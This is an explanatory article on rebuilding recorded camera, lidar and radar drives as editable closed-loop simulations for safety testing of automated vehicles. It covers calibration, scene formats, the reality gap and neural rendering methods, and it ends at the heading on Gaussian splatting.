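# Turning recorded camera, lidar and radar data into simulations for autonomous-vehicle safety testing

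## Why recorded drives are turned into simulations

Developers of automated vehicles test their software partly in simulations built from recordings of real drives. They use the camera, lidar (laser scanner) and radar data to rebuild the place and its traffic as an editable virtual scene, then run the driving software inside it. Simulated sensors give the software images and distance measurements, and its steering and braking change what those sensors pick up next. Developers can then test a new release in situations too dangerous to stage on a public road.

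Here, the driving system is the software and hardware under test that sense, plan and steer. The ego vehicle carries that system and its sensors. A log is the time-stamped record of sensor, position and vehicle data from one drive. An actor is any other road user in the scene, such as a car, cyclist or pedestrian.

*Neural Rendering for Autonomous Driving* (Lindström, 2026), a doctoral thesis from Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, describes a motorway driver who brakes sharply and avoids a collision when a car in the next lane suddenly swerves into their path. If an automated vehicle had been braking instead and had logged the event, the log would contain only one outcome, a near miss. A safety engineer would also want to know whether the vehicle would still have stopped in time if the other car had cut in half a second earlier, or if the vehicle had braked later. The engineer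 would also ask whether a lane change would have been safer, and whether next month's software release would do as well as the old one.

### What the vehicle senses and how it decides

A camera records the light that reaches each pixel during a short exposure. It captures lane markings and brake lights well but doesn't measure distance. A lidar sends out laser pulses and times their echoes, producing a cloud of points at known distances. A radar sends out radio waves to measure an object's distance and how fast it is approaching or receding, and it keeps working in darkness and bad weather. During the cut-in, the camera shows the car's brake lights, the lidar places points along its side, and the radar gives the closing speed. Many cameras read an image row by row, and a scanning lidar collects its points one after another, so different parts of a single frame show fast traffic at slightly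 different times.

Driving systems turn these measurements into steering and braking in two main ways. In a modular system, perception software detects and tracks objects, prediction software forecasts their movements, planning software chooses a path, and control software carries it out. An end-to-end system replaces most or all of that chain with a neural network that turns raw sensor data into driving decisions. Some developers combine the two approaches, for example by training perception and planning together but keeping control separate.

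### Replaying the log

The simplest way to try new software on the cut-in is log replay, in which the engineer feeds the unchanged log to the driving system and records what it detects and what it would do. This is an open-loop test, meaning the system's outputs do not affect its later inputs. Developers can run such tests automatically over large collections of logs, and replay works well for narrow questions, such as whether the new perception software detects the car as it crosses the line.

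Replaying a recorded drive fails as soon as the new software drives differently. Suppose the recorded ego vehicle held its speed for two seconds after another car began to cut in, but the new release brakes at 4 metres per second squared straight away. On a real road, the vehicle would be 2 metres behind its recorded position after one second and 8 metres behind after two. The replay still shows images from the recorded path, with the other car as close as it was without braking. From then on, the software is responding to a situation that its first decision would have changed. Shadow testing, in which new software runs aboard a vehicle that a person or an older release is driving, has the same limit. It exposes the software to far more traffic, but the vehicle records the software's commands without carrying them out.

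Answering the engineer's questions requires closed-loop simulation, in which the driving system's actions change what it senses next. In the practitioner study *Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing* (2025), professionals described open-loop tests as mainly useful for single components and closed-loop tests as the way to examine interactions and decisions. Just under 30% of participants raised a lack of dynamic simulation as a concern.

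Even when the simulation responds to the ego vehicle's actions, it still needs a way to move the other actors. If they repeat their logged paths, they move realistically but react to nothing, and *Controllable risk scenario generation from human crash data for autonomous vehicle testing* (2025) notes that any departure from the recorded drive then breaks the interaction. For example, if the ego vehicle drives more slowly than it did in the recording, a following driver who would have braked in reality may hit it from behind. The benchmark *DriveE2E* (2025) accepts this limitation in exchange for realistic and repeatable traffic. Its half-closed arrangement generates new sensor data for the ego vehicle and replays the paths of all other actors. The usual alternative is to let algorithms drive the other actors, which then react, but sometimes in ways no human driver would.

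The driving system's behaviour can also prevent the encounter that a simulation is meant to test, a problem that *Scenario Orchestration for Closed-loop Policy Evaluation of Autonomous Driving* (2026) calls closed-loop drift. If a cautious new release approaches more slowly, for example, the other car may change lanes 40 metres ahead of it, leaving nothing to avoid. Passing that run therefore shows very little about how the release handles a close lane change. The paper proposes adjusting the actors while the simulation runs so that the intended encounter still happens.

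Engineers also label closed-loop tests by which part of the real product they include. In software-in-the-loop testing, the actual driving software interacts with a simulated environment. In hardware-in-the-loop testing, physical equipment such as the vehicle's control computer receives simulated inputs. In vehicle-in-the-loop testing, a physical car moves while some or all of its surroundings are virtual. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026), a mapping study of 235 papers, points out that these labels do not specify which of the remaining components are real.

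### Why road miles do not fill the gap

Real traffic reacts, so a road test is closed-loop by nature. The difficulty is that the events that matter most are so rare. In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the US research organisation RAND, worked out how far automated vehicles would have to drive to prove themselves. If R is the probability of completing one mile without a failure, then n failure-free miles demonstrate that reliability with confidence C, where

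C = 1 − Rⁿ, and so n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R).

In 2013, US traffic crashes killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that autonomous vehicles have a fatality rate no higher than this, developers would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. That would take a fleet of 100 vehicles about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, and any death would raise the required mileage. To estimate a similar fatality rate to within 20%, developers would have to observe about 96 deaths, which would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet.

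By the end of June 2026, the robotaxi company Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, almost exactly the RAND figure. That distance is more than enough to measure common kinds of harm. In September 2026, Waymo reported 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities. Deaths are much rarer. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 271 million miles, so even a record with no deaths would be at the edge of statistical significance. In reporting its data to March 2026, Waymo still didn't list fatal crashes as a separate category because it had driven too few miles.

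Waymo's crash statistics also combine miles from many software and hardware versions, while an engineer has to judge one new release before it carries passengers. Waymo uses the crash data as a retrospective check and decides on each release beforehand through a separate safety process. However many miles they cover, the statistics can't show what would have happened if a particular car had cut in half a second earlier.

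A closed test track gives engineers more control than a public road. They can stage a cut-in with an inflatable car and repeat it, but each run takes time and money, and a track lacks the variety of a motorway.

### Object lists, game engines and reconstructed scenes

The virtual world needs more or less detail depending on which part of the driving system is being tested. In a modular system, the planning software receives a list of objects with their classes, sizes, positions and tracks, not images. An engineer can write this list directly, so moving the cut-in half a second earlier means changing a few numbers, without simulating a camera. Simulators that use such lists are useful for planning and control, but as *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) notes, they cannot run a system that takes sensor data as input.

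Perception software needs simulated raw sensor data because its job is to produce the object list. An end-to-end network needs it too, since it has no intermediate list into which an engineer could insert a car. Even a modular system needs it if the test is to cover the whole system. If the planner always receives a perfect list, the test never shows how it handles a car that perception reports three tenths of a second late, a delay that may decide the outcome on a motorway.

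For years, simulated sensor data usually came from game engines. Artists model the roads, buildings and vehicles, programmers write rules for the traffic, and the engine renders what a camera or lidar would pick up. Engineers control everything in such a world, but building it takes a great deal of manual work, and its variety is limited by the library of models. Lindström adds that realistic sensor output requires detailed knowledge of sensor specifications, which manufacturers often don't disclose. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* lists heavy computation and a mismatch with real sensor data among the drawbacks of graphics-based simulators.

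A reconstructed scene is instead built from a recorded drive. Software learns the shape and appearance of a real place from the log, separates the moving actors from the background, and renders new sensor data from positions that the ego vehicle never occupied. UniSim was one of the systems that showed this could support closed-loop tests on full driving datasets. For the cut-in, the engineer gets the recorded stretch of motorway and the recorded car, and can shift that car's path in time without anyone having to model the crash barrier by hand. However, the scenes inherit the biases of the recordings, so a fleet that has only driven in sunshine provides only sunny scenes.

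### The reality gap

A reconstructed scene is still a model, so a test result is only as reliable as the model's match to the real road. Researchers use "reality gap" to mean any difference between a simulated test and the real test it represents. The two may differ in the images, other drivers' behaviour, tyre grip or the computer's timing.

Lambertenghi and colleagues distinguish two ways the gap between simulation and reality can make a test result wrong. The first is false confidence, which occurs when the simulator is easier than reality and doesn't expose failures that the real vehicle would have. For example, if the rendered car stands out more sharply from the background than the real one did, the perception software detects it earlier, the ego vehicle brakes earlier, and the release passes a test it would have failed on the motorway. The second is a false alarm, a failure that exists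 only in the simulator. If the renderer smears the car as it crosses the line, the software may miss it and crash, and engineers then spend weeks on a defect that the vehicle does not have. False confidence can put a dangerous release on the road, and it is harder to notice than a false alarm because engineers have no reason to investigate a passed test.

Rendering affects test results in practice. *RECAST* (2026) ran one camera-based planner, GTRS-Dense, through closed-loop scenes in which only the method of drawing the other vehicles changed. Every method took the vehicles' bounding boxes (the boxes that mark each vehicle's extent) from the same log frames and moved them to the vehicles' current positions in the simulation. The outcomes, which included collision avoidance, staying on the drivable road and completing the route, still differed between methods. Because the planner was the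 same throughout, an engineer who had seen only one of those runs might have blamed or credited the planner for an effect of the renderer. Comparing renderers cannot show which result a real drive would have given, but it does show that a simulated crash may not be the driving system's fault.

The RECAST result is an instance of the real-to-sim gap, the part of the reality gap that appears when a system trained on real data runs on simulated sensor data. The older problem is the reverse, sim-to-real transfer, in which developers train a system in simulation and find that it performs worse on real roads. They can adapt the training, for example by varying the simulated images so widely that real images amount to one more variation. In a safety test, the driving system has typically never processed a rendered image before, and Lindström finds that the real-to-sim gap has received much less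 systematic study. Some researchers, including Lambertenghi and colleagues, instead use "real2sim" for any method that builds or calibrates a simulation from real data.

A conclusion about safety drawn from a reconstructed scene depends on three conditions. First, the road, other cars and their movements must match what was there or, in an edited version, what could plausibly have been there. Second, the simulated sensor data must resemble what the vehicle's own cameras, lidars and radars would have recorded in that scene, at least in the respects that the driving system responds to. Third, given those data, the simulated ego vehicle must brake and steer as the real one would, with the same delays and the same grip on the road.

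Evidence that one part of a simulation is accurate does not show that the next part is. A scene with the right geometry can still produce images that cause a detector to make errors. Even when the images are convincing, the simulated brakes may engage too quickly, so that the ego vehicle stops short of a car it would have hit in reality.

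## From one vehicle's log to a shared scene format

Each sensor records the motorway cut-in from its own position on the vehicle, and may use its own clock. Before rebuilding the scene, engineers have to work out where each measurement belongs in the world and when it was taken. They then add the other road users' paths and the road layout, and write the result to files that a simulator can open.

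### Calibrating the sensors and their clocks

Intrinsic calibration describes how a sensor measures. For a camera it covers the focal length and lens distortion, which link each pixel to a direction in space. Extrinsic calibration gives the sensor's position and angle on the vehicle. *The Road Ahead in Autonomous Driving* (2026), which introduces the KITScenes dataset, reports extrinsic calibration accurate to 1 cm and 0.1 degrees. The effect of an angular error grows with distance. The lidar points in KITScenes reach beyond 250 m, and at that range an error of 0.1 degrees shifts a point 0.44 m sideways.

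An error of one degree in a sensor's estimated angle misplaces an object 200 m away by 3.5 m. Waabi, a Canadian developer of self-driving trucks, warns that even a slight error in a sensor's estimated pose (its position and orientation) can cause several metres of misalignment. Waabi's UniCal method calibrates lidars and cameras from ordinary driving, which saves the cost of a dedicated calibration set-up for every vehicle in a large fleet.

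Sensor clocks need the same care. *OctoSense* (2026), which describes a multi-sensor recording rig, notes that sensors usually stamp their data with individual clocks that differ in start time, frequency, latency and drift. A constant offset is easy to subtract once measured, but drift is harder to correct because two clocks that agree at the start of a drive can disagree by the end. The KITScenes team avoided much of the problem by synchronising all the cameras in hardware. Many vehicles lack hardware synchronisation, so their engineers have to align the recordings afterwards from the timestamps.

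### From the sensor to the vehicle to the world

With calibration and timing in hand, software can convert each measurement from the sensor's coordinates to the vehicle's and then to the world's. NVIDIA's *Specification* for NCore, the chipmaker's open format for sensor logs, sets out the usual way to do this. Each conversion is a rotation R followed by a shift d, so that a point p becomes Rp + d. Packing R and d into one 4×4 matrix T lets software chain conversions by multiplying matrices:

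p_world = T_vehicle→world(t) · T_sensor→vehicle · p_sensor

The sensor-to-vehicle matrix comes from the extrinsic calibration and stays fixed, while the vehicle-to-world matrix changes with time t as the vehicle moves. NCore places the vehicle's origin on the ground below the middle of the rear axle, with x pointing forward, y left and z up. The world frame usually starts at the vehicle's first recorded pose, which keeps the coordinates small, and another fixed matrix relates it to an Earth-fixed frame.

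Suppose a lidar sits 1.5 m ahead of the rear axle and 1.8 m above the ground, and detects a point on a signpost 20 m straight ahead at its own height. In vehicle coordinates, the point is 21.5 m ahead and 1.8 m up. If the vehicle has driven straight for three seconds at 30 m/s, it is 90 m from its starting point, so the signpost is 111.5 m along the road from there.

If the lidar's clock runs 10 ms late, the software uses the vehicle's pose from 10 ms after the measurement, when the vehicle had moved another 0.3 m, and puts the signpost at 111.8 m. An extrinsic yaw error (a wrong angle about the vertical axis) of 0.2 degrees moves a point 50 m away sideways by about 0.17 m. The yaw error is present even when the vehicle is parked, but a clock error has no effect when the vehicle and its surroundings are still, so a calibration check in a garage can pass even if the timing is wrong.

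Errors of this size matter for the cut-in. If the other car drifts sideways at 1 m/s, an offset of 0.17 m changes when it crosses the lane line by 0.17 seconds, about a third of the half-second shift the safety engineer wanted to test.

The vehicle's path usually comes from satellite positioning and inertial sensors, sometimes refined by matching one lidar scan to the next. Dataset publishers release these paths, but outsiders have no perfect reference to check them against. In *123D*, Dauner, Charraut and colleagues (2026) tried an indirect check on eight datasets, seven of them real. They rebuilt 100 scenes from each with Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as many soft, coloured 3D blobs and projects them onto the image. They rebuilt each scene twice, once with the released poses (the vehicle's positions and orientations) and once with poses re-estimated from the lidar alone,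 then compared the rendered images with camera frames left out of the reconstruction.

The two sets of poses differed by 0.09 m on average for the Waymo perception dataset and by 0.46 m for nuScenes. Neither set is ground truth, so the 0.46 m difference is not a measured error in nuScenes. The re-estimated poses are more likely to be wrong, because the released nuScenes poses produced clearly better images and the dataset's 32-beam lidar may give the matching algorithm too little data. On most of the other datasets, the released poses also did as well as the re-estimated ones or slightly better.

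### Correcting a lidar sweep

A typical rotating lidar takes 100 ms per sweep. At 30 m/s the vehicle covers 3 m in that time, so software that applies a single pose to the whole sweep misplaces the last points by 3 m. A straight crash barrier then appears to have a step where the end of one sweep meets the start of the next.

Engineers correct this by looking up the vehicle's pose separately for each point. The correction requires a timestamp for every point, according to documentation for a lidar positioning package on the site of ROS, a common software framework for robots. If a log keeps only one time per sweep, engineers have to guess the missing times from the direction of each beam. Cameras with a rolling shutter, which read an image row by row, need a similar correction.

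Correcting for the ego vehicle's motion still leaves errors in the positions of other moving objects. Suppose the lidar beam passes over another car 50 ms before the camera captures it. At 30 m/s, that car moves 1.5 m in between, so its lidar points don't line up with its pixels even with perfect calibration. Aligning them requires information about the other car's motion.

### Road users and the road

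That knowledge comes from boxes, which give a road user's position, size and heading at one moment, and tracks, which link one road user's boxes over time. Human annotators draw or check the boxes in smaller datasets, while detection and tracking software generates them in larger ones. Some newer reconstruction methods, such as IDSplat, also track road users automatically.

Automatic labels are cheaper but less reliable. Dauner and colleagues compared annotations across nine sources and found that acceleration values were visibly more spread out in the automatically labelled datasets, which they attributed to boxes jittering from frame to frame. At ten boxes per second, a single box placed just 5 cm too far forward implies a braking spike of 10 m/s², harder than most cars can manage. Smoothing the track can reduce these spikes, but heavy smoothing also understates the braking in a real emergency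 stop.

Manual labels also have gaps. Annotators labelled nuScenes twice a second, and 123D interpolates the labels for the frames in between, so a swerve that begins and ends within half a second may barely show. Datasets also categorize objects differently. Argoverse 2 and KITTI-360 give a cyclist and the bicycle separate boxes, and Waymo's perception dataset labels e-scooters as pedestrians. A converter that merges such labels without checking them can produce pedestrians that move implausibly fast.

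The last component is a map of lanes, boundaries, crossings and junctions. Some datasets include a map of a whole city, some provide a small map for each log, and others have none. The largest collection that Dauner and colleagues examined, NVIDIA's 1,707 hours of driving, has no map, so anyone simulating lane-based traffic from it must derive one or find one elsewhere.

### Putting public datasets into one log format

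Every public dataset has its own file layout, axis directions and software. Researchers who wanted to combine several used to write a converter for each. The older shared tools discarded much of the data, and two of them, trajdata and ScenarioNet, drop all sensor data and resample every log to one fixed rate.

The 123D project's Python package, py123d, stores each kind of data as a separate stream of timestamped events at its original recording rate. A separate table records which camera frame, lidar sweep and vehicle state belong together, but users can instead request the data nearest to any chosen moment. The package standardises the axes but keeps each dataset's original labels, with optional mappings to common categories. The first release, described in the paper, covered eight real datasets with 3,300 hours and 90,000 km of driving, plus synthetic data, but no radar. According to the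 release notes on PyPI's *123D* page, the developers added radar in June 2026 and an optional field for the uncertainty of the ego vehicle's pose in September.

NVIDIA designed NCore specifically for scene reconstruction. A log consists of independent components for data such as poses, calibration, images, lidar rays, radar detections and boxes, and each lidar ray has its own timestamp. The main design rule is to store nothing that software can compute from the other data. The lidar component therefore holds rays as the sensor measured them, not points already placed in the world, so an engineer who later gets a more accurate estimate of the vehicle's path can apply it without rewriting the lidar data. Engineers can also read NCore logs with py123d.

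A common format makes large experiments across several datasets practical, though researchers may then favour the kinds of data that the datasets share. *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026), from the German research group KE:SAI, describes a single driving model trained on about 1,800 hours of public data and evaluated on six benchmarks, one of them run in the simulator AlpaSim. The model can take lidar input, but the group trained it on front-camera images because some of the benchmarks have no lidar.

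### What the scene formats carry

NCore and 123D files hold what a vehicle recorded, but a simulator needs a description of the world that it can change. For this, the industry mostly relies on formats from ASAM, a standards body for automotive development and testing, and on OpenUSD, which began in film animation.

| Format | What it describes | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| OpenDRIVE | Road geometry, lanes and their meaning | Full 3D surroundings; moving traffic |
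| OpenSCENARIO XML | Manoeuvres and events involving vehicles and pedestrians | The 3D models themselves, which it references by file path |
| OSI (Open Simulation Interface) | Messages between simulator, sensor models and traffic models during a run | Some low-level signals, such as raw radar waveforms |
| OpenMATERIAL 3D | Structure of 3D models and the physical properties of their surfaces | Traffic events; weather; dirt or rain on a sensor |
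| OpenUSD | Assembly of a 3D scene from many files | A standard vocabulary for lanes and traffic manoeuvres |

For the cut-in, an OpenDRIVE file would hold the motorway lanes, and an OpenSCENARIO file would define when the other car changes lane and how quickly. To test the earlier cut-in, the engineer edits one value in the OpenSCENARIO file. While the simulation runs, OSI messages pass the positions of both vehicles to a sensor model, which returns what the sensor would detect. According to ASAM's *Introduction* to OpenMATERIAL 3D, the scenario file and the OSI messages refer to the same 3D models, so every tool uses the same model of the car.

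OpenMATERIAL 3D matters because a simulated surface that looks right in camera images may reflect lidar or radar signals incorrectly. The red and white paint on a stop sign, for instance, reflect laser light differently. The standard lets a modeller add an invisible second texture to the sign, where each colour identifies a file of physical properties, such as surface roughness or measured reflectance at different wavelengths and angles. Version 1.1.0, which ASAM (2026) released on 6 November, adds light sources and glowing surfaces, including headlights, streetlights and traffic lights, for scenes at night and in tunnels.

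An ordinary drive does not record most of these properties. The strength of a lidar return depends on the material, the distance and the angle at which the pulse hits the surface, and the recorded value combines all three effects. Whoever fills in the material files needs laboratory measurements or a library of typical values, so this part of a reconstructed scene often does not come from the recorded road.

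At ASAM's *Proposal Workshop* in February 2026, experts from carmakers, sensor manufacturers and simulation companies concluded that OSI often suffices for testing planning software but not for some detailed sensor models. A physically accurate camera model needs the amount of light at each wavelength, and a radar model may need the raw waveform. Suppliers currently write proprietary interfaces for such data, which makes it hard to move sensor models between simulators.

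A real control unit can send instructions back to a camera, for example to change its exposure as the vehicle enters a tunnel, but ASAM notes that OSI mainly supports communication in one direction. Without a return channel, a simulated camera's image can stay dark where the real camera would have adjusted within a few frames, causing the driving system to fail through no fault of its own.

Work on a fix is at an early stage. ASAM held a first workshop to gather ideas in September 2025. The next steps set out at the February meeting include collecting use cases, specifying the physical effects each kind of sensor model must cover, and writing a concept paper for a later standardisation project. The project's page still lists the workshop as upcoming and gives the project's start, end and release dates as "tbd".

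### Storing Gaussian scenes

The ASAM formats were developed around roads and objects modeled by hand. Scenes reconstructed with Gaussian splatting consist of millions of blobs rather than modeled surfaces. Until 2026, developers exchanged these scenes mostly in file formats that had no formal standard, but two general 3D formats now support them.

AOUSD, the alliance behind OpenUSD, added Gaussian splats as a native type of scene object in version 26.03. Each splat has a position, orientation, size and opacity, and coefficients that make its colour vary with the viewing direction. According to OpenUSD's documentation, the underlying design can be extended to neural radiance fields (NeRFs), which store a scene in a neural network, but the ready-made type is for splats.

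The other format is glTF, a common format for delivering 3D models, maintained by the Khronos Group. Radiance Fields' *The Khronos Group* (2026) reports that Khronos ratified a Gaussian splatting extension on 3 September 2026 without announcing it, in a change to its public repository. The base extension has no compression, and software that does not support it draws the splats as a sparse cloud of points. A document at 3GPP, the mobile-network standards body, describes a proposed MPEG extension that would add splats that change over time.

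OpenMATERIAL 3D builds on both formats, so an ASAM scene could in principle point to a file that contains splats. However, ASAM does not list splat support among the additions in version 1.1.0, and a splat's standard attributes describe only how it looks, not how strongly it reflects a laser pulse or a radar wave. A developer can store such values in extra fields, but another company's simulator would not be able to interpret them.

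### Cam2Sim and a street in Munich

*Cam2Sim* (Jannussi, Lambertenghi and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that handles the whole conversion from a recording to scenarios for CARLA, an open-source driving simulator based on a game engine. The tool needs only images from a front camera and the camera's poses. The paper also tests the results against real drives.

The tool detects parked cars in the images, or in lidar data if available, and merges repeated detections of the same car into one position. A person can then correct the bounding boxes. The tool downloads the road layout from OpenStreetMap, a volunteer-made map, and converts it to OpenDRIVE. It trains a Gaussian splatting model of the street from the same camera images, after masking out the sky and the ego vehicle's bonnet. During a run, CARLA calculates how the vehicle moves, and the splatting model renders the camera view from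 each new position.

For the test, the researchers drove a modified Volkswagen Passat along a 450 m residential street with three bends and parked cars that narrow the lane. A neural network called DAVE-2 steered from camera images while a separate controller held the speed at 20 km/h. They ran the network three times each on the real street, in the reconstruction with CARLA's own graphics, and with the splatted images.

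The real car and the simulated car with splatted images both completed the street every time. With CARLA's graphics, the simulated car failed every time after covering 20% to 23% of the route, leaving the road twice and hitting a car once. The road layout and parked cars were the same in both simulations, so the images caused the difference. An engineer using only CARLA's graphics would have reported a serious steering fault that the real car did not have.

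Finishing the route is a weak test, though. The simulated car's path differed from the real reference by 2.2 m on a measure of how far two paths separate, and the simulated car steered more smoothly than the real one. It was outside the driving corridor for 67% of the run, by an average of about half a metre during that time. On a street narrowed by parked cars, a half-metre deviation can cause the vehicle to scrape a mirror.

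The splatted cars in the reconstruction also do not fully line up with CARLA's own cars. Jannussi and colleagues checked the geometry by comparing the areas that road, cars and background occupied in CARLA's view and in the real images. The overlap was 0.85 for the road, where 1 would be perfect, but only 0.58 for cars. The driving system steers by the splatted cars, while CARLA detects collisions with its own, so a near miss in the rendered images could count as a crash, or a visible crash could count as a miss.

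The evidence comes from one street, one steering network and three runs per condition. Nothing else on the street moved, and the network did not control the brakes, so the test included nothing like the cut-in. The team plans to add moving objects.

### Editing a recorded drive with NuRec

The German test-equipment maker dSPACE handles moving traffic by connecting reconstructed scenes to its existing simulator. The scenes come from NuRec, NVIDIA's reconstruction software. NuRec has three parts, according to NVIDIA's *Data Ingestion*: data ingestion tools, a reconstruction service and a rendering service. Users with their own recordings must first validate them, convert them to NCore and generate an auxiliary dataset, according to NVIDIA's *Prepare Data for Use with NuRec*. NVIDIA distributes finished scenes as USDZ files, a packaged form of OpenUSD.

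dSPACE's *From Recorded Sensor Data to Scalable Simulation Workflow* describes a workflow in which an engineer writes or edits the traffic in OpenSCENARIO. The company's own models calculate how the ego vehicle and the traffic move, and NuRec renders the camera images from the new positions. Engineers can also add vehicles from a library as movable groups of splats. For the cut-in, an engineer could keep the recorded motorway, make the lane change happen earlier or later, and perhaps replace the car with a lorry.

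An engineer can write any path for the ego vehicle into an OpenSCENARIO file, but dSPACE states that users can adjust the path and the camera settings only "within certain limits", because the recording shows the street from one route. OpenSCENARIO cannot express those limits, and dSPACE gives no figure for them and no comparison with a real drive. The workflow centres on cameras. NuRec supports lidar simulation, but dSPACE has yet to add lidar and radar to the link, so the test leaves out sensors that many driving systems depend on.

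### Modelling the site instead of the drive

A test team can also start by modeling a place, such as a junction or a test track. It can then run any number of scenarios in the same model, which does not depend on a single vehicle's route.

*DriveE2E* uses recordings from roadside cameras. Four pairs of raised cameras, plus extra ones for blind spots, covered the whole of each of 15 junctions in Beijing. Software detected and tracked the traffic in 100 hours of video, and the researchers selected 800 scenarios. The raised cameras can follow a cyclist who passes behind a bus, whereas a single car's log would have a gap in the cyclist's track. Any vehicle that stays in view throughout a scenario can serve as the ego vehicle, and CARLA simulates its cameras, lidar and radars.

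The junctions took much more manual work. The team imported detailed lane maps into a road editor and corrected them against satellite and street-level images. They took buildings from OpenStreetMap, added traffic lights by hand, and aligned everything in 3D modelling software. CARLA replaces the recorded vehicles with ones of roughly the right type and size from its own library. The dimensions did not always match, so the team had to adjust the bounding boxes.

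The team scored each track for completeness and compliance with traffic rules, and discarded scenarios with low scores. This filter removes tracking errors, some of which look like impossible driving, but it may also remove real violations that matter for safety testing, such as a driver running a red light. The benchmark is therefore weak evidence of how often such violations occur, and a safety team that copied the method would want to review the discarded scenarios by hand.

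Mcity, the University of Michigan's 32-acre test site for automated vehicles, has a digital model of its grounds. NVIDIA reports that the university is adding physics-based models of cameras, lidar, radar and ultrasonic sensors, and plans to align real sensor recordings with the simulated data. A closed site suits this work because engineers can survey it precisely, stage a manoeuvre with a real car and repeat it in the model. NVIDIA's announcement promotes the company's software and includes no results.

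### What the conversion loses

Each conversion drops something, and the losses are easy to overlook because the finished scene loads without an error. According to NVIDIA's *Argoverse 2 Dataset* page, its converter does not export the dataset's detailed road map. StandardE2E's *Supported Datasets* describes another tool for combining datasets, which merges the Argoverse 2 lidar data into one sweep in the vehicle's frame. That tool also fills in default values where a dataset lacks some type of data, and users who don't check can mistake these values for measurements.

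Converting a log to a scene format removes more information. An OpenSCENARIO file holds a path for the other car but not how uncertain the tracker's estimate of that path was. It also omits details specific to one vehicle on one day, such as the camera's exposure, dirt on its lens and echoes the lidar missed. Engineers leave these out partly because they want a scene that other vehicles can drive through. But if the original vehicle detected the cutting-in car late because of a dirty lens, the shared scene no longer contains the cause.

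Two simulators can also read the same file correctly and still produce different sensor data. OpenUSD treats the method for projecting and sorting splats as a hint to the renderer. Its example sorts them by depth along the viewing direction, whereas the glTF extension specifies distance from the camera. The two orders can differ near the edge of a wide-angle image, which changes how overlapping splats blend. For lidar, NVIDIA's *Omniverse Lidar Extension* lets users choose whether to correct the simulated points for the vehicle's motion. If the driving system is designed for corrected points but receives uncorrected ones, the 3 m error from the sweep at 30 m/s returns, even though the road, the traffic and the 3D models are identical.

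Even the same product can give different results in different types of test. In software-only tests, which do not have to run in real time, dSPACE's users can apply an extra program that removes artefacts from the rendered images. dSPACE does not offer this program for closed-loop tests with the vehicle's real control computer, which must run in real time. The same driving software may therefore detect the same car a few frames earlier in one set-up than in the other.

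Dauner and colleagues measured how much datasets still differ once they share a format. They trained camera-based vehicle detectors on one dataset at a time, with all the data read through 123D. On a detection score from 0 to 1, the detectors reached 0.41 to 0.67 on their own dataset but only 0.10 to 0.46 on others. The team also recorded synthetic data in CARLA, with cameras positioned as on the nuScenes vehicle. A detector trained on those images scored 0.24 on nuScenes, while the same design trained on nuScenes scored 0.57. The CARLA-trained detector did no better than detectors trained on real data from differently equipped vehicles. Even with matching file formats and camera positions, the images differed enough to more than halve the score, though the experiment compared training data rather than two simulators running the same scene.

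## Reconstructing streets and moving road users

Once engineers have calibrated the log and tracked its road users, software can build the scene. Most methods start with a rough model of the street and correct it repeatedly. They render the view from a known camera position, compare it with the real image, and adjust the model to reduce the difference.

### Fitting the scene

If a rendered lane marking is darker than the recorded one, the software calculates how much each number describing the scene contributed to the error. It then adjusts all the numbers by a small step to reduce the error and moves on to another image. It does the same with lidar sweeps, comparing distances instead of colours. *IDSplat* (Lindström, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025) runs 30,000 of these steps for each scene.

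The loop needs a renderer in which a small change to the scene causes a small, calculable change in the image. Ordinary computer graphics does not meet this requirement at object edges, where a pixel shows either the car or the road behind it, and a tiny shift can switch the pixel from one to the other. Neural radiance fields and Gaussian splatting, the two main ways of storing a reconstructed scene, avoid this jump by letting everything in the scene be partly transparent.

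To test a reconstruction, researchers withhold some recorded frames from the fitting process and compare them with rendered versions. The most common score, PSNR (peak signal-to-noise ratio), measures pixel-by-pixel agreement in decibels, and a gain of 3 dB means roughly half the squared error. The withheld frames come from the same drive, often a tenth of a second away from a frame used for fitting, so a high PSNR is weak evidence that the reconstruction will look accurate from another lane.

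### Colours and distances along a ray

A neural radiance field (NeRF), a method that Mildenhall and colleagues introduced in 2020, is a neural network that takes a point in space and a viewing direction and returns a density and a colour. To colour one pixel, the renderer follows a ray from the camera through that pixel, queries the network at a series of points along the ray, and adds up the results:

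C = Σ T_i α_i c_i, with α_i = 1 − exp(−σ_i δ_i) and T_i = Π_{j<i} (1 − α_j)

Here c_i is the colour at sample i, σ_i is the density there, and δ_i is the distance to the next sample. Density and distance determine the opacity α_i, the share of light that this stretch of the ray blocks. For example, a density of 1.83 per metre over half a metre gives an opacity of 0.6. T_i is the share of light that gets past all the nearer samples.

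Take a ray that grazes the edge of the car cutting in, with a crash barrier behind it, and suppose the half-finished fit has left some haze in front of the car:

| Sample | Distance | Opacity α | Light getting through, T | Weight T × α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haze in front of the car | 19 m | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Edge of the car | 20 m | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.54 |
| Crash barrier | 30 m | 0.9 | 0.36 | 0.324 |

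The car supplies just over half of the pixel's colour and the barrier about a third. The remaining 0.036 comes from whatever lies beyond the barrier. This mix is sensible for a camera, because a real pixel at the edge of a car also mixes the car with its background.

Weighted averaging works less well for lidar. *UniSim* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) calculates the distance a lidar would measure by applying the same weights to the sample distances. In the example, this gives 0.1 × 19 + 0.54 × 20 + 0.324 × 30 = 22.4 m, or 23.3 m after dividing by the total weight of 0.964. Either way, the simulated point lies in empty space between the car and the barrier. A real lidar would normally report the car, the barrier, or both as separate echoes.

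The error shrinks as the opacity becomes more concentrated at a single surface, because one sample then carries nearly all the weight. UniSim encourages this during fitting by penalising weight far from the distance the real lidar measured. Stray points are still most likely at the edges of objects, where two surfaces contribute to the same ray.

The other drawback of a NeRF is the amount of computation it needs. A full-HD image has about two million pixels, so with 50 samples per ray the renderer queries the network about 100 million times. Later versions stored most of the information in a grid of learned features instead of in the network. This allowed the network to be much smaller and cut training times from hours to minutes on the small scenes used at the time.

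### Gaussian splatting

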